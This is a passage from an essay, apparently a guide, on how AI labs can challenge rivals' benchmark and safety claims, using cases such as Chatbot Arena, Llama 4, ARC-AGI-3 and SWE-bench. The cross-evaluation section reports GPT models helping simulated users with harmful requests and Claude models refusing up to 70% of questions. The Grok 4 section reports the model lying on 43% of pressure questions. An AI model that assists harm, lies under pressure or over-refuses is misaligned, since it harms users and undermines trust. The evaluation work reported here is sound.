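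The critic's own evidence may be confidential too. Logs can contain secret test questions, which could end up in training data if they spread, and may reveal details of the critic's internal tools. The critic should remove those details and share the logs through a restricted link. It shouldn't use leaked documents or anything a colleague remembers from a previous job at the rival. The law varies between countries, so a lawyer should approve the first notice. The lab can then reuse it as a template, so its engineers won't need a legal review for each minor correction.

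### Cohere and Chatbot Arena

The history of one private complaint is fairly well known, though it went to a leaderboard operator rather than a rival lab. Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two anonymous models, asks which is better, and ranks the models by the results. Cohere, a Canadian AI company with models on the leaderboard, made inquiries to Arena in November 2024, and Arena published a policy in December.

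Researchers at Cohere and elsewhere still saw differences in how Arena treated companies. They analysed two million battles, shared their recommendations with Arena, and then published a paper in April 2025. They mainly objected that companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. In the months before Meta released Llama 4, they counted 27 private versions that appeared to be Meta's. Google had 10, the start-up Reka had one, and academic labs had none. They identified the versions by asking each anonymous model who had made it, which is only roughly reliable.

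"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes an experiment in which researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena in March 2025 without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. A critic who gives private notice doesn't have to announce every test beforehand, and announcing this one could have spoiled the result.

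Arena replied in public with six objections:

| The researchers' claim | Arena's objection | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models make up 8.8% | Open models make up 40.9% | Different definitions of "open" |
| Private testing can add 100 points or more | It adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes | Whether to count real differences between versions |
| Identical models can get different scores | The gap is within the margin of error | Both are true |
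| Large labs get preferential treatment | Any company can submit as many versions as Arena has room for | Equal permission or equal use |
| Arena hadn't stated its policy on private tests | The policy had been public since 1 March 2024 | What the policy made clear |
| Training on Arena's data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used a different test | What the improvement measures |

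The first objection is almost entirely about the definition of "open source". Arena counted models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, as open source, but the researchers excluded them from the 8.8% figure. They put these models in a separate "open-weight" group, which they estimated had received 29.7% of Arena's data. If the 8.8% is also a share of the data, the two groups add up to 38.5%, close to Arena's 40.9%. A sentence defining "open source" might have avoided this part of the argument.

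On the second point, the two sides were measuring different things. The researchers simulated ten versions whose true quality varied, and picked the best. Arena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. By the best-of-N formula, a gain of 100 points from ten versions implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, so two versions would typically differ by more than 70. The researchers also tested two real variants of a larger Cohere model, which differed by only 38 points. This suggests that the simulation exaggerated the gain, although one pair is weak evidence.

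Arena's 11 points cover only luck in the voting, which Arena argued fades as new votes come in. It considered any larger gain a real improvement in the model, and thought it good that companies could find their best version this way. The researchers worried that a company could use these tests to find the version that best suits Arena's voters, who might not want the same things as other customers, and more votes won't settle that disagreement.

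The identical copies show how both sides could be right. Arena gave margins of error of 27 points for one copy and about 20 for the other. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the difference between two identical models has a standard error of about 17 points, so a gap of 17 could easily arise by chance. But the researchers had submitted identical models to show that luck alone can produce a higher score, which a company can then choose. They should still have printed the margins of error, which Arena says it had given them.

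Arena also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers counted four from Cohere, but only on the main leaderboard until March, and said these were part of their experiments. Arena's count makes it harder to argue that it refused Cohere access, but doesn't show that small labs knew they could test several versions at once. Arena promised to state explicitly in a future policy that labs can do this, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made it clear.

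The 112% is the relative increase in one model's win rate against another, from 23.5% before training on Arena's data to 49.9% afterwards. The comparisons used ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions, with an AI model judging the answers. The researchers noted that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those from Arena's voters. However, that correlation might be weaker for a model trained on similar questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would gain on the real leaderboard.

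Arena announced two other changes. It would mark which models it had retired from the battles. The researchers had found 205 that it had dropped almost entirely without saying so. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would also label the new model's score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. This rule would have applied to Meta's 27 versions but not to Google's 10. The researchers had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a firm limit on private versions. Arena also said it was working with them to amend the paper's claims.

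The private contact may have helped to produce the December policy, though Arena might have published it anyway. It didn't prevent a public argument over definitions and margins of error. The recipient most needs to check a draft's tables, definitions and strongest claims. Recommendations are the least useful part for finding errors, because the recipient can agree or disagree with them without finding a wrong number.

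Cohere was also in a different position from a lab complaining about a rival. Arena could change the rules for every company on its leaderboard, whereas a lab can correct only its own pages. Arena doesn't sell a competing model either, so the two were less likely to appear to be making a deal. But Cohere's models were on the leaderboard, so readers had the usual reason to check its claims.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

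In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, two direct competitors, tried a cooperative version of private notice. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and each switched off some external safety filters to allow this. Both published their reports on 27 August.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, write that Anthropic exchanged results with OpenAI before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings about how to use the models. They don't mention either company having a right to change or block the other's report. OpenAI (2025) discusses Anthropic's findings in its own report, so it must have seen at least the main results before publishing it.

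Both companies had good reason to worry about misunderstandings. Anthropic ran most of its tests with a harness it had built for its Claude models. In many of these tests, OpenAI's models had to write instructions to tools as ordinary text instead of using the special mechanism OpenAI provides. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the format in about 6% of all conversations. Bowman and colleagues admit that this setup was harder and less familiar for OpenAI's models than the one they were intended for.

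OpenAI had a similar problem with a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. The automatic grader made more mistakes on Claude's answers than on those of OpenAI's models. In one case, a landlord who despised babies, old people and people with disabilities wanted a professional way to hide this from tenants. Claude Opus 4 told him to consider only things like credit scores and rental history, and to apply the same criteria to everybody. The grader counted this as a failure because Claude hadn't refused outright. After reading many such answers, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on that test.

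Both companies used the tools they had and described the limitations, and neither seems to have treated the other's models unfairly on purpose. If these mistakes can happen when both sides are cooperating, they can certainly happen when one lab secretly tests a rival's model in launch week. A short private exchange lets the people who know the model best point out such mistakes.

The exchange could have led both companies to soften their criticism, since each was about to be criticised by the other. Both still published unflattering results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, and OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts. Readers can't tell what either company changed after seeing the other's results, and a list of those changes would have addressed any suspicion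 that they had agreed to tone down their reports.

The project was also slow. Anthropic did its testing in June and early July, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the reports came out. Bowman and colleagues expect such coordinated projects to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising, and suggest that labs can reach more people by publishing their tests for others to use. An email is enough for a dispute about one number in a launch table.

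### An example

In this invented case, a lab called Corvane has published a score of 81.0% for its model Tern 2 on a coding benchmark with 500 tasks. Its rival Larch runs the model six times and gets 74.6, 75.0, 75.6, 76.4, 77.6 and 78.0%, an average of 76.2% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Corvane's score is 4.8 points above that average. If Corvane ran the test once and its result varies as much as Larch's, the gap has a standard error of √(1.4² + 1.4²/6), or about 1.5 points.

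Larch also gets close to Corvane's number when it gives the model two attempts at each task, so it asks how many attempts Corvane allowed instead of calling the score false.

> **To:** Head of evaluations, Corvane
> **Copy:** Corvane technical report contact
> **Date:** Tuesday 9 March 2027
> **Subject:** Tern 2 coding score: question and publication date
>
> Your launch page of 4 March gives Tern 2 a score of 81.0% and describes it as "one attempt per task". We attach a copy of the page that we saved on 5 March.
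>
> We ran the same checkpoint six times with your published harness and settings, on all 500 tasks. Our average was 76.2%, with scores from 74.6% to 78.0%. The gap is about three times its standard error, so we doubt that chance explains it. If we count a task as solved when either of two runs solves it, we get 80.8%.
>
> Did your score use more than one attempt per task? If so, please change the footnote to "best of two attempts" or replace the score with the one-attempt result, and note the change on the page. If not, could you send us your results for each task? Our settings and logs are at the restricted link below. The logs contain test questions, so please don't share them.
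>
> We plan to publish our results on Tuesday 16 March at 15:00 UTC. If you reply by then, we will print up to 300 words from you in full. If you are rerunning the test and tell us by 15 March when you will finish, we can wait until 19 March. We may publish sooner if you reject our result without giving a reason, or change the score without saying so. If you show that your score is right, we won't dispute it, and we will publish your explanation if you agree.
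>
> We work for a competitor and will say so in our post. Please don't send us anything confidential, or any information about unreleased models, prices, costs or customers.
>
> Evaluation team, Larch

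## Taking the concern to a leaderboard, an evaluator or a regulator

A critic who gets no useful answer from a lab can take the concern to somebody who doesn't sell a competing model. An evaluator can retest the model, a leaderboard can remove a score, and a court or regulator can demand documents and impose a penalty. But the critic gives up control over the timing and wording, and may never learn why a complaint led to no action.

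### What outside testers can offer

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, has published rules for its tests. It tests leading models on unpublished puzzles and requires the companies whose services it uses not to store them. If it suspects that a company has targeted these puzzles or manipulated a result, it investigates. It can then remove the score, announce the removal, and bar the company from future tests. A rival lab has none of these powers and could rerun the test only on the public puzzles.

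A complaint won't necessarily lead to a new test, though. ARC Prize chooses which models to test and says it is too small to test them all. It may take up to 30 days after a model's release to publish results, by which time most of the attention to the launch has passed. It also bases each score on a single run. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives ARC-AGI-3 results at only one level of reasoning effort because the testing window was short.

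Testing is also expensive, which makes evaluators depend on the companies they test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the cost of running that model at six levels of effort under two harnesses. The twelve runs cost almost $360,000 in total. (ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, and the cheapest of these cost over $17,000, so ARC Prize must have made an exception or counted differently.) Five AI labs began sponsoring ARC Prize in November 2025. In March 2026, ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* listed Google among the sponsors, at $100,000.

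ARC Prize says sponsors have no influence over its tests and no special influence over the design of its benchmarks. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about it. Three academics review the methods, though not every result. But in March 2026 ARC Prize was telling potential donors that some of them could join advisory groups on the criteria for its next benchmarks, and that large contributors might be invited onto its board. These offers are hard to reconcile with the policy. A critic who complains about a sponsor's model can reasonably ask whether that sponsor has such a role, though the offers don't show that any sponsor got a better score.

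An evaluator may also have signed a non-disclosure agreement with the lab, so it might know the answer to a critic's question and not be free to give it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access that no rival would get, both to the model's raw reasoning and to what METR calls a "railfree" version. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement in exchange, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the page. Secrecy about funding does more damage. Branford and Kraft argue that the undisclosed partnership between OpenAI and Epoch AI over FrontierMath undermined the conditions for a trustworthy test.

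Before sending an evaluator anything, the critic should ask it who pays for its work and whether the lab can veto what it publishes. The critic can then reuse the private notice as the referral, attaching the lab's reply, and should request a specific action, such as a rerun, a label or the removal of a score. A competitor should also promise to publicise the result if it clears the rival.

### Meta's two versions of Llama 4

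Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. One of them, Maverick, was already second on Arena, then called LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the version that Arena's users had voted on was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had tuned to please human judges. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta openly labelled this version as experimental, but many people assumed it was the one they could download. They soon noticed that the public version didn't write the same expressive answers full of emojis.

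Arena responded within three days, in a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted. It wrote that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model. It released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests so people could read the answers. It also promised to add the public version to the leaderboard and update its policies.

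The public version did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below several competitors, most of them older models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Arena could settle the matter in a way a competitor couldn't. OpenAI could have paid people to compare the two versions of Maverick, but few readers would have trusted its poll. Arena already had the votes, and it could put the public version through the same contest as every other model. It also moved quickly, because it didn't need Meta's agreement to publish the contests or to test a model anyone could download.

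However, Arena announced no penalty for Meta in its statement. Arena's own rules had left room for the misunderstanding, if it was one, and Arena apologised, according to Tech Edition. The new policy didn't end the arguments about special versions. Later that month, "The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private versions that Meta had apparently tried out before the launch.

People also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the questions in benchmark tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied this on X and wrote that Meta would never do it.

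In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him from the interview as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

LeCun's admission is consistent with Al-Dahle's denial, because a lab can pick the best of several models for each test without having trained any of them on the questions. A critic can cite LeCun as evidence that Meta selected its results, but not that it trained on the test questions or that Al-Dahle lied.

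LeCun's claims also warrant some caution because, as The Decoder reports, he was leaving to start his own AI company, and he had little reason to protect Meta's reputation. His account of Arena matches what outsiders had already found. He is the main source for the claim about the other benchmarks, and he didn't name them in the quoted remarks.

LeCun said Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". That seems a much heavier punishment than anything Arena imposed. But Zuckerberg may have been reacting more to the model's poor reception than to the fudging, since he would have had reason to be angry about a flop even if nobody had fudged the scores.

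### OpenAI and the ARC-AGI-3 harness

The next dispute was about a score that a lab considered too low. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules for itself, and a model scores well if it needs few actions compared with people. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had a score of 7.8%, and on 24 July Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%. Five days later OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

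ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to keep working out the game from scratch. Once the record reached 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part. OpenAI reran the games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens.

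The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But the two models had played different games:

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's | Hidden | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's | Hidden | 30.2% |

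Nobody can tell from these figures which model would win on equal terms. OpenAI's settings raised Sol's score on the public games by 25 points, to 2.9 times what it was. If they also multiplied its score on the hidden games by 2.9, Sol would get about 22% there and Opus 5 would stay ahead. If they instead added 25 points, Sol would get about 33% and take the lead. Opus 5 might improve with a different harness too. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it cleared every level with one that Nvidia built.

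ARC Prize gives every model the same plain harness to make the scores comparable, as the SWE-bench team does in its own tests. OpenAI objected that the same harness can suit one company's model worse than another's. The Decoder also reports a question about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

François Chollet, who created the benchmark, replied that there had been "a lot of back and forth" between ARC Prize and OpenAI over the right way to test the company's models, especially over compaction. He welcomed the company "starting to figure out the answer". He considers a harness built to solve the benchmark off limits but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He admitted that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", which he could accept if the settings and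 the cost were clearly reported. The Decoder read this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage, though Chollet didn't say so in the remarks it quotes.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize published its results under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing a long task, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. Astra's best scores on the hidden games were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize explained that the first harness compares models under identical conditions, while the second measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It said it would report both from then on.

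This was a good outcome for OpenAI, probably in part because of how OpenAI had argued. The company used games that anyone could play, described the two settings, and gave its score with ARC Prize's harness beside the new score. ARC Prize could check all of this. It also kept the result OpenAI disliked, so readers didn't have to take either side's word for which harness was fairer.

But publishing two numbers makes it easier to mix them up. The Next Web found that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses. It admitted making the same mistake in its own coverage. The proper comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, still shows a very large improvement.

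### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark on which it and many other companies competed. OpenAI had published the benchmark in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended that other developers stop too.

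One reason was that the benchmark marked correct answers as wrong. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers examine each. It found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that weren't in the description. A model that failed only these 82 problems would score 83.6% on the benchmark, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

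The other reason was contamination. OpenAI first noticed it in its own GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description didn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting.

OpenAI then checked three models: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, it gave GPT-5 the description, the tests and the original programmer's fix, and told it to spend 15 turns trying to get the tested model to reveal what it had memorized. A second model graded how much the tested model revealed. GPT-5's questions might have contained the answers, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this. Staff then read the examples that OpenAI published.

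All three models had memorized some of the answers. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix after seeing a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's description and fix when given only its identification number.

OpenAI didn't accuse Anthropic or Google of cheating. The test problems come from public software projects that many companies use as training data, so a model can learn the answers without anybody intending it. OpenAI also included its own model in the audit and described how it had first found the fault there, which made the audit harder to dismiss as an attack on competitors.

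OpenAI still had an interest in the result, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, 80.9%, on the benchmark OpenAI was telling people to ignore. OpenAI gave one striking example for each model but didn't report how many answers each had memorised. Readers therefore can't tell which company's score had gained the most from memorisation, and the audit doesn't support the claim that Claude's lead came from contamination.

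OpenAI doesn't mention telling Anthropic or Google before it published. Giving them a week's notice would have done little harm, because the faults had been there for a long time. The two companies could have used that week to repeat the questioning on their own models. They might have found a flaw in the method, or confirmed it and supplied the missing counts.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In a later audit, however, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were also broken. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a finding that made its own advice look bad. But a developer that had followed the advice would have replaced one faulty test with another, which is a good reason to have someone other than a competitor decide when to retire a benchmark.

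### Advertising bodies, courts and regulators

A leaderboard can enforce only its own rules. Other bodies can act on what a company says on its website or in its advertising, but each covers only certain kinds of statement, and they are usually too slow to affect a launch.

| Route | Who can complain | What has to be shown | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Advertising Division (US) | Competitors, for a fee, and others | That an advertisement makes a factual claim, which the advertiser must then support | About 20 working days on the fast track, otherwise months |
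| Lanham Act lawsuit (US) | A business that the claim has harmed or is likely to harm | A false or misleading claim that matters to buyers, and the harm | Weeks or months for a temporary order, often years for a verdict |
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Anyone can report, but the agency decides whether to act | That the claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers on something that matters to them | No deadline, often over a year |
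| California's SB 53 | Anyone can write to the state's attorney general, who alone can sue | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | No deadline |
| EU AI Office | Companies that build on the model have a formal right to complain | A breach of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | No deadline |

The National Advertising Division is the American advertising industry's own complaints body. The advertiser has to produce evidence for its claim, so a rival lab that complains doesn't have to prove the claim false. The fast track is for simple questions, such as whether a chart needed a note about the number of attempts. A dispute over reruns would go through the slower process. The Division recommends changes and publishes the outcome. It can't fine anyone, but it can refer a case to the Federal Trade Commission if a company refuses to cooperate. The complainant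 isn't allowed to use the decision in its own advertising, which should reduce the suspicion that it complained for publicity.

The Lanham Act, a federal law, allows a company to sue a competitor for false advertising, but ordinary customers can't use it. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiff must have suffered harm to its sales or business reputation. If a claim is literally false, courts generally presume that it deceived people. If the numbers are right but the comparison misleads, as with xAI's chart of Grok 3, the plaintiff usually needs a survey or similar evidence that customers misunderstood it.

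A company that advertises a test result takes on an extra risk under this law, because a rival can win by showing that the test doesn't prove the claim, without showing that its own product is better. Technical papers are harder to challenge than launch pages. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court refused to treat a scientific article's conclusions on a disputed question as false advertising.

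A lawsuit also lets each side demand the other's internal documents. This is one of the few ways a critic can find out what a lab's staff knew when they published a score. But the lab can also demand the critic's test records and messages, including any about the critic's own flattering charts.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising without proving intent to deceive, and it expects companies to have evidence before they make a claim. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Commission alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text. Workado agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. The case resembles a complaint about an inflated benchmark score, but the alleged gap was 45 points, and the tool did little better than chance. The agency is unlikely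 to bring a case against a lab that reported 75% when it should have reported 72%.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. The law therefore doesn't cover an inflated mathematics score, but it could cover a safety result that understates such a risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a critic would need to show more than an honest mistake. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They must also publish a safety report with each new frontier model, so a launch without one, like Grok 4's, could now break the law.

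In Europe, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. A company that builds its product on a model can make a formal complaint about the model's developer. A rival lab usually doesn't qualify, but it can still send the Office its evidence. An independent panel of scientists can also alert the Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and test it. Developers must properly evaluate models with systemic risk, so the Office has more reason to look at a careless safety test than at an exaggerated coding score.

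In an ordinary dispute over a capability score, a critic should start with the leaderboard's operators or an independent evaluator, who know the test and may be able to answer while people still care about the model. A formal complaint makes more sense when a lab keeps using a number in its advertising after someone has shown that it is wrong, because by then the critic has the record of notices and replies that a lawyer will ask for.

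If a safety test hides a serious danger, the critic shouldn't wait for the slower steps to fail. It can notify the lab and the authorities on the same day, and give the authorities technical details that would be dangerous to publish.

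## How to criticise a rival lab in public

A critic can publish a complaint in an hour without anyone's permission. Doing so straight away is reasonable when anyone can already see the fault, when people are relying on the score right now, or when a private notice has received no useful answer. But readers will know, or soon find out, that the critic works for a competitor. Three public disputes from 2025 and 2026 went very differently, partly because of what the critics claimed.

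### Grok 4's missing safety report

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in its catalogue of models. Willison (2025) noted the next day that it had no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. So the evidence was public before any rival spoke.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who had been reluctant to comment because he works at a competitor, then wrote that there was no information about any safety tests and that it was "unclear if any safety training was done". In a post that Al-Sibai quotes, Samuel Marks of Anthropic admitted that Google and OpenAI "have issues" too, but wrote that they at least do something to assess safety before a release and document what they find, whereas "xAI does not".

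Only xAI knew whether it had run any tests, and Barak allowed for this by writing "unclear". Marks's sentence could mean either that xAI had documented no tests or that it had run none. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied the second claim. He said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. The company didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed. Marks's wording had given xAI's side a claim it could deny without addressing the missing document.

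Marks accused xAI of breaking with the best practices of other major labs, which sounds like a competitor's idea of how xAI should behave. He could have made a better argument by quoting xAI's own promise, because a critic who does that can't be accused of inventing the standard. Nolan reports that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI promised to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments.

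xAI did publish a card in the end. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the release, and its contents mattered. With the safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 60% on the text questions of a virology test on which, according to xAI, human experts average 22.1%. xAI had added filters against help with biological and chemical weapons. On a test of whether a model lies under pressure, Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions.

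The card covers the versions on sale in August, so it doesn't show what happened in July. The August versions answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's main refusal test, but by then xAI had added safety instructions to the text the model reads before each conversation. Barak may well have been right when he complained that the version he saw gave advice on chemical weapons.

xAI kept up the practice with its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). The criticism may have contributed to this, but so may the law. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the safety framework that xAI (2025) updated in December states that it complies with California's new transparency law.

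Publication also let critics make more specific objections, which nobody outside xAI could have made in July. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that xAI's limit for the lying test would let it release a model that lies on almost half the questions.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI staff overstated GPT-5's achievements in mathematics. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are still open. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then announced that it had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems and that all of them had been open for decades.

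Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reports. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom hadn't known about. The Decoder adds that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

Bloom had no reason to write to Weil privately first. He had compiled the list Weil was relying on, the papers were already in print, and the false claim was spreading quickly. He also explained the mistake in one sentence, so Weil could see at once where he had gone wrong. Weil acknowledged the error, said he had misunderstood Sellke's post, and deleted his own post, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*.

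People at rival labs joined in. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a pun about OpenAI believing its own hype. Neither remark added evidence, but both men are famous, so they probably helped the correction reach people who had seen only Weil's post.

Some of the criticism also went too far. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But according to Sherwood News, Sellke's post was about solutions that other people had published. It was Weil who presented them as discoveries. Finding papers that the keeper of the list had missed is also useful.

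### Mistral's OCR 4

On 23 June 2026 the French company Mistral released OCR 4, a model that turns scanned documents into text. Mistral AI's *Mistral OCR 4* (2026) claimed the "top overall score on OlmOCRBench (85.20)", a public benchmark for this task. But in March a competitor, Datalab, had reported 85.9% for its own model, Chandra OCR 2. CodeSOTA, a site that collects scores, ranked that result second on its page *Chandra 2*, so Mistral's would have been third at best.

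Vik Paruchuri of Datalab complained that Mistral had understated the score of his model, Chandra, and a Google DeepMind researcher amplified the complaint. Anyone could compare the published scores and see that Mistral's wasn't the highest, so Paruchuri could fairly say this at once. It was harder to judge whether Mistral had tested Chandra badly. In August the benchmark section of Mistral's page described OCR 4 as first "amongst the models we tested" and the competitors' scores as "internal reproductions". Mistral had therefore run the other models itself, so an objection to how it ran them should normally start with a private question about the settings.

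The difference in scores was also small. The benchmark has roughly 7,000 pass-or-fail checks, so by the standard error formula, two models need to be about 1.2 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and Chandra was ahead by 0.7. Mistral had no good grounds for claiming first place, but Paruchuri couldn't have shown that his model was better either.

Around the same time, Paruchuri corrected his own score for Datalab's *chandra-ocr-2* from 85.9 to 85.8. The public change history shows that he updated the description and the chart and added a note giving both numbers. Few readers would have cared about a tenth of a point, but critics who correct such small errors in their own work are easier to believe when they point out someone else's.

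Two months after the launch, Mistral AI was still claiming the top score in the highlights of its page, without the words "amongst the models we tested" or a correction note. It had edited other parts of the page. A reader in meetpateltech's Hacker News thread *Mistral OCR 4* had found it odd that Mistral counted Hindi and Japanese among "Rare Languages", and by August the page called them "specialized" instead. The Decoder's *Mistral's new OCR model beats competitors in 72 percent of blind test* repeated the benchmark claim and a month later still didn't mention the dispute.

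| Case | What the critics could show | Response | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI had published no safety report | An adviser said that xAI had run tests, but gave no results | xAI published a report after six weeks |
| Erdős problems | The solutions were already in print | Weil admitted the mistake | Weil deleted his post |
| Mistral OCR 4 | A competitor had already reported a higher score | No correction note on the page | The claim was still there two months later |

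Weil probably backed down quickest because Bloom had no competing product and nobody could dispute that the papers existed. A competitor lacks the first advantage but can often gain the second by basing its criticism on something readers can check for themselves.

### What to put in the post

A fair criticism starts by quoting the lab's exact claim, with a link and the date. In the Erdős case, the whole error was describing problems "listed as open" as "previously unsolved", and a paraphrase might have lost that distinction.

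The evidence comes next, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, along with a plain statement of what the critic doesn't know. The first sentence deserves the most care because people will share a screenshot of it without the rest. A critic who opens with "Something is very wrong at Mistral" and doesn't mention the 0.7 points until the fourth paragraph has misled most of the audience.

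A critic should disclose their employer in the same post, for the same reason, and not only in their profile. "I work on the model that this chart puts second" is more useful than the name of a company, and someone who owns shares in the employer should mention those too. Disclosure matters even more when the critic also designed the test. Pulse, another document-reading company, tested OCR 4 on its own benchmark for extracting tables and ranked its own product first, with 93.5% to Mistral's 86.2%. Pulse says the benchmark is its own and has made it open, so readers know the ranking isn't independent and can check the test.

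The critic should then mention any comparable fault at their own lab, which is the part people are most likely to leave out. In the posts that Al-Sibai quotes, Barak named four other developers that normally publish safety reports, but didn't mention that OpenAI had itself released models before their reports were ready. Marks named faults at Google and OpenAI and none at Anthropic. Either of them could have made an admission in one sentence, and it would have pre-empted the most obvious reply. Fixing the fault first is better still. A critic who can't find one can show that they looked by writing "I checked our last three launch pages for the same problem".

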